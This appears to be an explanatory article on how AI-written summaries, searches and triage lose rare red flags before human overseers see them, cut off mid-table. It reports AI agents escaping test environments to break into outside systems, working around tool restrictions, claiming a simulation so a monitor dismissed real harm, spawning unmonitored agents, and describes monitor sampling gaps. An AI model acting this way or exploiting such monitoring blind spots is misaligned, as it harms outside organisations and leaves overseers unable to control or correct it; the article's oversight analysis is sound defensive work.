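# How AI-Written Summaries Can Hide Rare Anomalies from Human Overseers

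## What overseers read instead of raw logs, and where rare events get lost

Organisations that run computer systems keep logs, which are time-stamped records of who signed in, which files a program opened, which commands it ran and what came back. AI agents are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps. Organisations that run them also keep transcripts, which are full records of what an agent was told, reasoned, did and received back. The people who oversee these systems used to read the records, or the alerts that simple rules picked out of them. Increasingly, they read another AI model's summary of the records, its search results, or its verdict that an alert needs no further attention. This saves a great deal of time, but people may never see a rare event even when the records show it clearly.

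Suppose a company's AI agents maintain its software and produce a million log entries over a weekend. On Monday morning, a reviewer opens a one-page report on those entries, written by a language model. It has a paragraph on the work done and a list of twenty items that may deserve a look. Ten of the million entries are red flags that she would want to see, such as an agent opening a password file that its task did not call for, or an agent switching off a backup job. Everything in the report is true, but it may include all ten red flags, some of them, or none.

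### Why she does not read the logs herself

At five seconds an entry, a million entries would take her about 1,390 hours, or 35 working weeks. Agent transcripts are worse because a single run can be enormous. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined one run in which an agent had to write a machine-learning research paper. The transcript was almost 13 million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), which is about 650 hours of reading at a rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token. The main agent had delegated work to 79 sub-agents, whose part of the transcript held 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who followed only the main agent would have seen about a tenth of the record.

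Shorter runs are not much easier to inspect. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports that 3,973 runs by coding agents averaged 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters. In a small test, five people used a standard text viewer to search 25 runs. Each had ten minutes to answer five look-up questions, such as which run contained a command repeated at least twenty times, and two of the 25 answers were right. The same people got 21 right with a viewer that draws each run as a graph. The comparison favored the graph viewer, since everyone used it second and the questions suited visual search, but the low score for raw text under time pressure is plausible.

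Hiring more readers does not solve the problem for long because, as Pilditch and colleagues point out, reviewer time cannot keep up with the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models. They are also wary of AI-assisted analysis, which produces more text to interpret, can make errors that are hard to check, and risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

### The five stages between the logs and a decision

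The pipeline from raw logs to a decision has five stages: collection, search, summary, triage and human reading. Each stage can lose a red flag in a different way. Real systems sometimes merge two stages or change their order.

Collection brings the records together. Some never arrive, because a machine did not log the event, someone deleted the file, or a filter removed it for good reasons unrelated to oversight. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) drops empty and incomplete runs from its worked example before any analysis begins. This is sensible when the aim is to measure ability fairly, but an overseer looking for trouble would want those runs back, since a run that crashed or that someone stopped halfway is a likely place to find it. Coverage is the share of relevant records that enter the pipeline.

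Search then picks out the records worth a closer look, and its results depend on what the searcher thought to look for. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find agents that had refused their task, and found a few cases. When they read transcripts by hand, they saw that models worded refusals in many ways, and that some plain refusals contained no obvious keyword.

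A summary condenses what the search returned, and it can omit an important fact even when the model had that fact in its input. This can easily happen with sub-agents. The tool that Pilditch and colleagues built labels each sub-agent by the instructions it received, and they warn that what the sub-agent actually did may differ. A summary based only on those labels would describe the assigned work and omit any departure from it.

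Triage closes some of the remaining items without further review and escalates the rest to a person. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates security alerts, does this daily because alerts arrive faster than analysts can open them. A red flag that triage closes goes into the discarded pile, which holds everything the pipeline set aside and no person read.

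The reviewer comes last, and may skim the page or misjudge an item on it. The best measurements of careful human reading come from law. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020), a guide to the software lawyers use to find documents relevant to a lawsuit, cites two studies in which human reviewers found on average 59% and 50% of the relevant documents they were given.

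### Recall, precision and the base rate

A few terms make these losses countable. Suppose that of the twenty items on the reviewer's page, six are real red flags.

| Term | Meaning | In the reviewer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all records that are red flags | 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000 |
| Recall | The share of real red flags that a stage, or the whole pipeline, passes on | 6 of 10, or 60% |
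| Precision | The share of passed-on items that are real red flags | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| Miss (false negative) | A real red flag that did not get passed on | The other 4 |
| Omission | An important fact in the source that the summary does not contain | The model read the entry about the backup job and left it out |

An omission happens at the summary stage, whereas a miss can happen at any stage, including collection, before a model has read anything.

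Recall and precision are easy to confuse because they share a numerator. University of Cambridge lecture slides on information retrieval describe precision as the probability that an item is relevant given that the system retrieved it, and recall as the probability that the system retrieved an item given that it is relevant. The reviewer can measure only precision. She can check the twenty items and find that six are real, but she can't count the four missing ones because they aren't on the page.

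Professional searchers make this mistake. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident on 51 topics. They searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant material, but they had only 20%. Their precision was 79%, meaning that most of what they looked at was relevant. Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often take high precision for a sign of high recall.

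### How the losses multiply

A red flag reaches a decision only if it survives every stage. The recall of the pipeline is therefore the product of the stage recalls:

pipeline recall = collection × search × summary × triage × human reading

Each factor counts only the red flags that survived the stages before it. Suppose collection captures 95% of them, search, summary and triage each pass on 90% of what they receive, and the reviewer recognises 80% of what she is shown. None of these figures looks alarming. Together they give

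0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.55

Of the ten red flags, on average 9.5 enter the pipeline, 8.6 remain after the search, 7.7 after the summary and 6.9 after the triage, and five or six lead to a decision. If the weekend had produced only one red flag, it would have had a 45% chance of going unnoticed.

No later stage can restore what an earlier one dropped. Even a flawless reviewer at the end of this pipeline would act on only 69% of the red flags, because the rest never reach her. For five equally good stages to preserve 95% of the red flags, each must preserve about 99% of those it receives. Grossman and Cormack apply the same arithmetic to document searches in lawsuits. If a keyword search, a machine-learning filter and a human reviewer each find 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, together they find 34%. At 85% each, they find 61%, or 72% without the keyword search. Grossman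 and Cormack advise lawyers to skip the keyword search where cost allows.

The product is exact only if each factor is measured on the red flags that got through the earlier stages. If testers measure each stage separately, on the full set of known red flags, multiplying the results gives an estimate that assumes the misses are unrelated. But the search and the summary could both miss the same oddly worded entry. If the misses overlap as much as possible, the pipeline above could do as well as its weakest stage, 80%. If every stage misses different entries, the losses add up to 55% and recall falls to 45%. The five test scores are compatible with any recall between these two, so only a test of the whole chain can settle the figure.

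### Why a sensitive alarm is not enough

If a model read every record in full and sent the suspicious ones straight to the reviewer, skipping most of the pipeline, the reviewer would get too many false alarms to check. Suppose the model marks 90% of the red flags and wrongly marks only 1% of harmless records. In the weekend's million entries, it would catch nine of the ten red flags but also mark about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless entries. Fewer than one in a thousand marked records would be a real red flag, and checking every marked record at a minute each would take the reviewer about 167 hours.

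This is the base-rate problem. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives its general form. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *b r* / (*b r* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. Axelsson worked out the consequences for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation that produces a million audit records a day, of which 20 come from attempted break-ins, ten from each of two attempts. Even if the detector catches every break-in, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, and Axelsson writes that "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Recall matters far less. Cutting it from 100%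 to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate only reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson said his inputs were assumptions, but warning signs this rare do occur in practice. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into real outside systems, about one in 23,500.

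False alarms matter more in larger collections. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) advise in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that someone looking for a rare and serious act, such as an agent deleting a database, should concentrate on avoiding misses, since it will be easy to sort the true cases from the false ones by hand. That is good advice for a thousand transcripts, because a 1% false-alarm rate leaves ten false alarms to check. For a million records, the same rate leaves ten thousand, and a person or an automated filter has to narrow them down before anyone can check them by hand.

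People want summaries and triage because they do that thinning. To get from 10,000 false alarms to the twenty or so that fit on a page, the later stages must discard 499 of every 500 while keeping the nine real alarms. A stricter threshold removes more false alarms, but it generally removes more real ones too.

### A good average can hide a recall of zero

A model that labeled every record "nothing unusual" would be right about 999,990 of the weekend's million records, an accuracy of 99.999%, but its recall would be zero because it would miss all ten red flags. The model that caught nine of the ten was wrong about some 10,000 harmless records, so its accuracy is only 99.0%. Anyone who chose between the two on accuracy would pick the first.

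For the same reason, the absence of an alarm almost always means that nothing is wrong. Axelsson calculated that the probability is close to 100% whatever the detection rate. A reviewer who has received a thousand correct all-clears has therefore learned very little about whether the system would have noticed a break-in.

Average scores for the agents themselves have this weakness too. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that agents with similar pass rates can differ in how prone they are to take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that fail a task, one through a small syntax error and the other by deleting a whole branch of the code. A pass rate counts both as the same failure. They also measured a gap of this kind in a simulated airline help desk. Two older models,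 GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about the same on completing tasks reliably, but customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often.

A summary can score highly for completeness and still omit every red flag. Suppose a weekend's logs contain 1,000 facts that a careful reader would consider important, including ten red flags. A summariser that left out only those ten would score 99% for completeness.

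## Collecting and searching the records: two reviews of AI agent logs in 2026

A model can summarise only the records it receives, so if collection or search misses some, the reviewer's summary may look the same as if nothing unusual had happened. In two large reviews of AI agent transcripts in the summer of 2026, the first search found too little, and the full extent of the gap became clear only weeks later. Anthropic was searching its own records for break-ins by its models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was studying the records of a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

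### Anthropic's search for break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model must break into a mock computer system and retrieve hidden text. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in exercises built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

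Anthropic started the search on a Thursday and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have got online. By Friday it had identified three incidents, which involved the six runs out of 141,006 mentioned earlier. Four of those runs attacked the same company. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

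Anthropic had not noticed either, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had built monitoring for its internal coding agents, but this work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts from the rest afterwards. The evidence was in the transcripts for three months, but in only six of 141,006 runs, which a sample can easily miss.

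In September Anthropic reported that its July review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent chooses its own queries and decides where to look next. Anthropic came across the missed transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. They included a record of a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026.

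The agent missed the January transcript because it never retrieved the batch containing it, so reading more carefully would not have helped. Anthropic now knows of seven runs in which a model broke into real systems, and the July search found six of them, or 86%. The search's actual recall is unknown, because the seven include only the cases that someone eventually found.

Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pressed Anthropic on the same weak point. In a follow-up letter, it listed questions it thought the company had not fully answered, including which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Reviewing a large number of records is less reassuring if they are a small share of those that exist.

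After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic changed its method and gathered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. These included everything produced by its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as sub-agent logs and transcripts from training environments and many evaluations unrelated to security. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed.

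The filter cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million and kept all seven known break-in runs. This raised the base rate of known break-ins about fiftyfold, from one in 69 million to one in 1.3 million. There were still far too many transcripts for people to review, since reading them at a minute each would take one person more than 70 working years. Screening them was also hard for a model. If Claude had wrongly escalated one harmless transcript in a thousand, Anthropic's staff would have received about 9,200 false alarms.

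### What finding the known cases again proves

The wider scan found the four known incidents again and, in Anthropic's words, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

Finding the four incidents again tested the whole search process. The incidents had to be in the 481 million files, the filter had to pick out the signs of internet access in them, and Claude had to detect that something had gone wrong. A failure at any of these steps would have left an incident missing from the results. The January incident is an especially useful test because the July search had failed to retrieve it.

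As a measure of recall, however, four cases are very few. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen, and a scan that caught 80% would do so 41% of the time. (Sampling the unflagged records, which a later section explains, gives a firmer estimate.)

The four cases were also probably easier to find than an average unknown one. Anthropic had studied them before it designed the wider scan, so it knew what traces they had left. All four came from cybersecurity evaluations built by one partner, in which the models reached the internet through a misconfiguration. A break-in during training, or through some other route, could look different.

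The filter excluded roughly 472 million transcripts. A break-in would be among them if the model reached an outside system without a recognisable address appearing in the text, or if the log ended too early. Harm that stayed inside Anthropic's own network would also be among them, because the scan looked for signs of internet access. That limit is sensible in a search for internet break-ins, but it is easy to forget when the result is summarised as "we checked 481 million transcripts".

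There is also some reason to worry about how well models read the records. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Claude did catch this incident in the wider scan. But Claude and the monitor were both reading another model's explanation of why everything was fine, and a more persuasive explanation might mislead them both.

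Finally, the September finding was limited to cases of "similar or worse severity", so it was compatible with any number of milder ones. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some of these. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world impact, and that may well be right. Still, many overseers would count an unauthorised form submission on a government website as a red flag.

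### METR's reading of 1,300 transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the OpenAI incident that had prompted Anthropic's search. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They concentrated on one week in July. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI, the company under investigation, searched for and assembled the data they requested.

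For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for indicators of an intrusion, including mentions of the vulnerabilities involved and of Hugging Face's internal systems. METR noted in its second report to OpenAI that the data it had received were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back. For that visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search, using the address of a message board that the agents had improvised in a shared software cache. It pulled every transcript containing that address from the relevant evaluation, for two models and one week, and found 1,196. Together with the earlier set, that made about 1,300.

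The difference was large. METR estimates that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the first 285 transcripts could have covered at most 41% of them. METR calls these transcripts a "selected set", and OpenAI may have had more matches than it shared. The simple match did better because an agent could not use the board without its address, whereas a list of intrusion indicators depends on someone guessing what an intruder will mention.

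The missing records also led METR to misread some of the ones it had. The team thought a recurring term in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. METR significantly expanded and revised its report after each return visit. The final version still includes some experiments from the earlier visits that METR could not repeat on the full data.

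#### Checking coverage with a second record

METR checked whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, so if no transcript contains the action that wrote a message, a transcript or part of one is missing.

From this, METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset, and some appeared to end early.

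The check takes little work, and anyone with two records of the same events can repeat it, but it gives more weight to agents that wrote more. An agent that posted 500 messages is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that posted once. The dataset could therefore contain 95% of the activity but a smaller share of the agents, and an overseer may be most interested in an agent that posted rarely.

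A sample from the board also cannot cover messages that agents sent elsewhere. For these, METR relied partly on OpenAI's estimate that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same software. METR also scanned the transcripts itself, and the scans suggested that other channels carried a small minority of the messages. It then checked the entries that its own filter had removed. The cache held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters that the agents used to mark messages. METR and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that they did not look like intentional communication.

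#### Delegating the reading

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million, a person reading at the pace assumed earlier for the 13-million-token run would need about 325,000 hours, or more than 150 working years, to read all 1,300. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised METR's limit to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle for a model to process the whole collection in about a quarter of an hour.

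METR therefore gave the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents, which often managed large trees of sub-agents, looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but METR complains that their reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

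Some errors were factual. An agent preparing an early draft of a chart missed a large amount of data, and the team did not notice for some time. Another agent reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

Other errors were harder to catch because each statement could be true. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent never clearly stated that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the episode, that agent replied that the original account may have *overstated* the concern, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no straightforward lie in either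 account.

These two kinds of error need different checks. Comparing the number of records in with the number out would catch the chart that left out data, but not the charitable account, because the analysis agent had read the right transcript and reported on the right event. A second opinion from the same model did not help either. Anthropic's monitor made a similar mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation, so the problem is not limited to one company's models.

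METR tried to check the analysis by hand, but short excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. It expects that the analysis contains other errors it has not caught. It also could not rule out deliberate deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the analysis, but it is not confident that it would have detected one.

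Better prompts reduced these errors somewhat, but METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. No one had the 150 years this would have taken, and METR writes that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

That defence is fair, but it is stronger for some conclusions than for others. When an analysis agent reports that something happened, it can point to the passage, and a person can read that passage in context. METR's account of the main events rests largely on such evidence and on the messages themselves. When METR writes that it did not find something, the reliability of that statement depends on how much the analysis agents overlooked, which nobody measured. METR words such statements cautiously, and overseers who delegate their reading would be wise to do the same.

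### A classifier that was silent because it was off

A collection failure can last much longer when nobody is investigating an incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, disclosed one that lasted eleven months. Anthropic uses classifiers, models that label text, to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

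The cause was a single flag, intended only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging. According to the report, as quoted by The Next Web, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anyone who looked at the review queue would have seen no alarms from the contractor platforms, just as if the classifiers had been running and the contractors had never asked about anything dangerous.

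But the lack of alarms was itself suspicious. Working classifiers that wrongly flagged only one exchange in a million would have produced about 133 false alarms over the period. They should also have produced true alarms, because some contractors were red-teamers, whose job was to try to get harmful answers out of the model. Comparing the number of alarms from each source with its amount of traffic would have revealed the fault within weeks.

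Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message sent by a person during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

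This is reasonable evidence that nothing terrible happened, but its strength depends on Sonnet 5's recall, which people cannot determine by reading only what Sonnet 5 flagged. Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, in February, had not considered the contractor platforms, and the company has now raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

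In the August report, Anthropic disclosed another silent failure. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had not filtered them "for several model generations without anyone noticing", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the document. Anthropic discovered this while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model.

#### Monitoring that reads a sample

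Even monitoring that works as designed may cover only part of the record. Mowshowitz also quotes the report on how Anthropic monitored its staff's use of AI agents as of July. One monitor read all the relevant outputs from the most common agent set-ups, but only 5% of other outputs that involved both extended reasoning and tools. Another read 25% of exchanges in which an agent's action might have a serious effect, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and an additional 0.02% of all traffic, though this last sampling was not consistently applied. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal agent use.

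Sampling is better at finding repeated behavior than single events. At a rate of 0.2%, a single harmful act has a one in 500 chance of being in the sample. If agents repeat the act a thousand times, and the monitor samples each occasion independently, the chance that at least one is in the sample rises to 86%. A small sample can therefore be enough for an overseer who worries about a general tendency, but not for one who worries about a single deleted database.

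The sampled records then went through another filter, which cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 so that researchers could review around 50 cases a week by hand. Mowshowitz notes that in two of the tests this filter also discarded most of the true alarms. He thinks the danger is in losing them in a predictable pattern, and that random losses would probably be tolerable because repeated misconduct would still surface.

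An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that nobody monitored either. Anthropic noticed because an agent deleted a large number of other jobs, and it would probably have missed agents that caused no such disruption. According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the company could not establish exactly what the agent had intended because logs were missing.

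### Choosing a search and accounting for the rest

Anthropic and OpenAI both began with a search that required judgment about what to look for, then made more progress with a cruder one. Anthropic replaced an agentic search with a scan for internet addresses, and OpenAI replaced a list of intrusion indicators with one piece of text. A mechanical filter applies the same rule to every record, and someone else can repeat it. The records it discards also form a well-defined set that people can sample later. An agentic search leaves a trail of what the agent opened, but it is much harder to work out from that trail what the search would have missed.

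Mechanical filters need predictable text to match. Internet access usually leaves an address, but a refusal, a lie or a reckless decision may not involve any particular word, which is why Dubois and colleagues missed plainly worded refusals with their keyword search. A model has to do some of the searching for red flags like these.

The two methods work best side by side, with each searching all the records. Suppose a mechanical filter and a model-led search each find 70% of the red flags, and their misses are unrelated. Keeping only the records that both methods flag would catch 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the red flags, while keeping those that either method flags would catch 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. The second approach also produces a longer list with more false alarms, which a person or a model then has to read. Anthropic's wider scan took the first approach, showing Claude only what the filter had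 flagged. It had little choice with 481 million transcripts, but an overseer with a few thousand could run both methods on all of them.

A search cannot find a record that never reached the store, so the overseer also needs to know how many records to expect. The overseer can get this number from the scheduler that starts the agents and compare it with the number of transcripts in the store. If the scheduler started 400 runs over the weekend and the store holds 391 transcripts, nine are missing, and breaking down both counts by machine, model and outside partner will often show where the loss occurred. Such a comparison might have exposed the batch that Anthropic's July search missed, which Anthropic found only because METR needed the files.

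The blog post on the risk report recommends keeping logging separate from the switch that turns off blocking, so that using the switch has no effect on the logs. It also recommends that an independent service write a receipt with the task's identifier and settings before each task begins. An automatic check can then compare the receipts with the logs. These are one blogger's suggestions, not a tested standard, but the contractor gap shows why the separation matters.

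Reconciliation misses any run that appears on neither list, because such a run produces no discrepancy. The unmonitored agents on Anthropic's cluster might have been such runs. Records that the agents' own software does not produce, such as the bill for computing time or the network log, can help reveal them. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its partner could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. A connection from a supposedly sealed test machine to the open internet should appear in those logs whatever the transcript contains.

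The reviewer's page should list what was not searched along with the findings. For the weekend's logs, a few lines would be enough: the system received 1,000,000 of an expected 1,040,000 entries; two machines sent nothing after 2 a.m. on Saturday; a filter for password files, backup jobs and outside addresses kept 20,000 entries, which a model read; and nobody read the other 980,000. The reviewer still can't tell whether the missing entries contain a red flag, but she knows which two machines to ask about before she starts on the list of twenty items.

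## Why summaries leave out the exception

Even when a warning sign is collected and found in a search, the model that writes the summary may not mention it. In February 2025 Anthropic described a working system that summarises AI activity for human reviewers. The description is detailed enough to show where a single unusual event could be left out.

### Anthropic's two levels of summary

In October 2024 Anthropic launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on a website. The usual safeguard for such a product is a classifier that scores each interaction separately. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain why they wanted more than such a classifier. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.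 A single click looks harmless in both cases, so the fraud is visible only across many interactions.

Anthropic's system first summarises each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. This interaction summary covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary with a breakdown of what the user did, an analysis of potential harms and citations to representative interactions. The model also assigns one of several tiers of harm, which the prompt defines with examples. Anthropic uses the tier to decide which users its staff should look at.

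The prompt also tells the model to flag overtly harmful use that the list of harms does not cover. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. A classifier trained on a fixed set of harms could easily have missed them.

The system is therefore good at finding patterns, and it can catch an obvious anomaly. A single odd event in an otherwise ordinary account is harder to catch, for several reasons that apply to most AI summaries.

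### Three tokens per interaction

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token usage summary from 300 interaction summaries of 300 tokens each. It has to compress 90,000 tokens into 1,000, which leaves about three tokens, or two and a half words, per interaction. To fit, it must merge most of the interactions into phrases such as "routine software maintenance". A sentence about a disabled backup job takes about 20 tokens, as much space as six interactions get on average. The summary can include some sentences like that, but each one leaves less room for the general account.

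The model also has to choose before anyone knows what the reviewer will ask. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses the problem with a standard result from information theory. Let *X* be the original text, *Z* the summary and *A* the answer to some future question. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

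*I*(*A*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

A summary can't contain more information about the answer to a reviewer's question than the original did. If Monday's summary left out the backups and the reviewer hears on Tuesday that someone tampered with them, she can't recover the event from the summary and has to go back to the logs.

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) measured how much information a summary loses in an extreme case. Claude compressed 2,000 made-up drug measurements from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then was asked about 20 of them at random. It answered eight correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other twelve. Given the full text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered almost every such question, even with 7,000 measurements, so the compression caused the loss. The true survival rate is probably lower than the 40% in this sample, since 800 measurements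 could hardly fit into 3,000 characters. Zahn and Chana also use these results to promote their own storage system, but it is hard to dispute that the compression lost facts.

Coding agents' reports on their own work also omit most of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, because a complete report would be as long as the log. A bigger worry for overseers is that the reports were almost as detailed when things had gone wrong as when they had not. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

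### What models have learned to keep

When space is short, a model keeps what it treats as most important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined this by having 13 models summarise medical trials, research papers and meetings in 10 to 200 words, then checking which questions could be answered from each summary. The subject of a medical trial appeared even in ten-word summaries, while its design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

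Models from different companies made broadly similar choices about what to keep, and those choices matched the ratings of 18 human experts only weakly. A model's answers when asked directly what it considered important did not predict what it would keep. These models were from 2024 or earlier, but if newer models are also similar to each other, a second summary from another company's model is a weaker check than it appears, because both models may leave out the same things.

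Rarity alone did not determine what the models dropped. Only 26% of the medical abstracts covered adverse effects, yet the summaries regularly included them. A summary might also mention a deleted database, since that looks alarming in almost any context. The greater danger is an event that looks ordinary by itself, such as opening a password file during a task that didn't require it.

A summary of a group can also leave out unusual items. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example with three customer messages. Two are about booking train tickets, and one asks for a cancellation and refund. The summary, "Questions about booking train tickets", is a fair description of the group, but it wouldn't help someone looking for refund requests.

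*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this effect on collections of 1,000 opinions. A model trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. The opinions of people who believed they were in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on a question about tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on a question about AI. Opinions that an algorithm identified as unusual scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by at most 0.002, so the bias is real but small. However, about a tenth of the opinions counted as unusual, and red flags are often a thousand times rarer.

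One proposed remedy is to choose a balanced sample across categories before summarising, as *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) suggests for customer reviews. This helps when minority items form a category, but it would do little for a single red flag, which would probably not be in the sample.

A model can also leave out an exception by making a statement too broad. If an agent ran the tests before 38 of 40 changes, a summary that reads "the agent runs tests before making changes" omits the two exceptions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for three kinds of broadening: dropping a quantity, restating a past-tense finding in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For medical articles, the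 odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries by human experts.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of this problem compared with a plain request for a summary. But the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so the problem is not inherent in AI summaries. The newest models in the test date from early 2025.

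### Summaries of summaries

Survival rates multiply across levels of summary, as they do across the stages of the pipeline. Zahn and Chana also tested repeated compression. They scattered 20 project rules through an 88-turn conversation, mentioning each rule once, as people do in real projects. One rule was to retry a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. A model then summarised the conversation, did more work, summarised the result and so on. Each figure in the last column below is a survival rate divided by the one before it.

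| Round of summarising | Total compression | Rules kept | Share of the previous round's survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 times | 91% | 91% |
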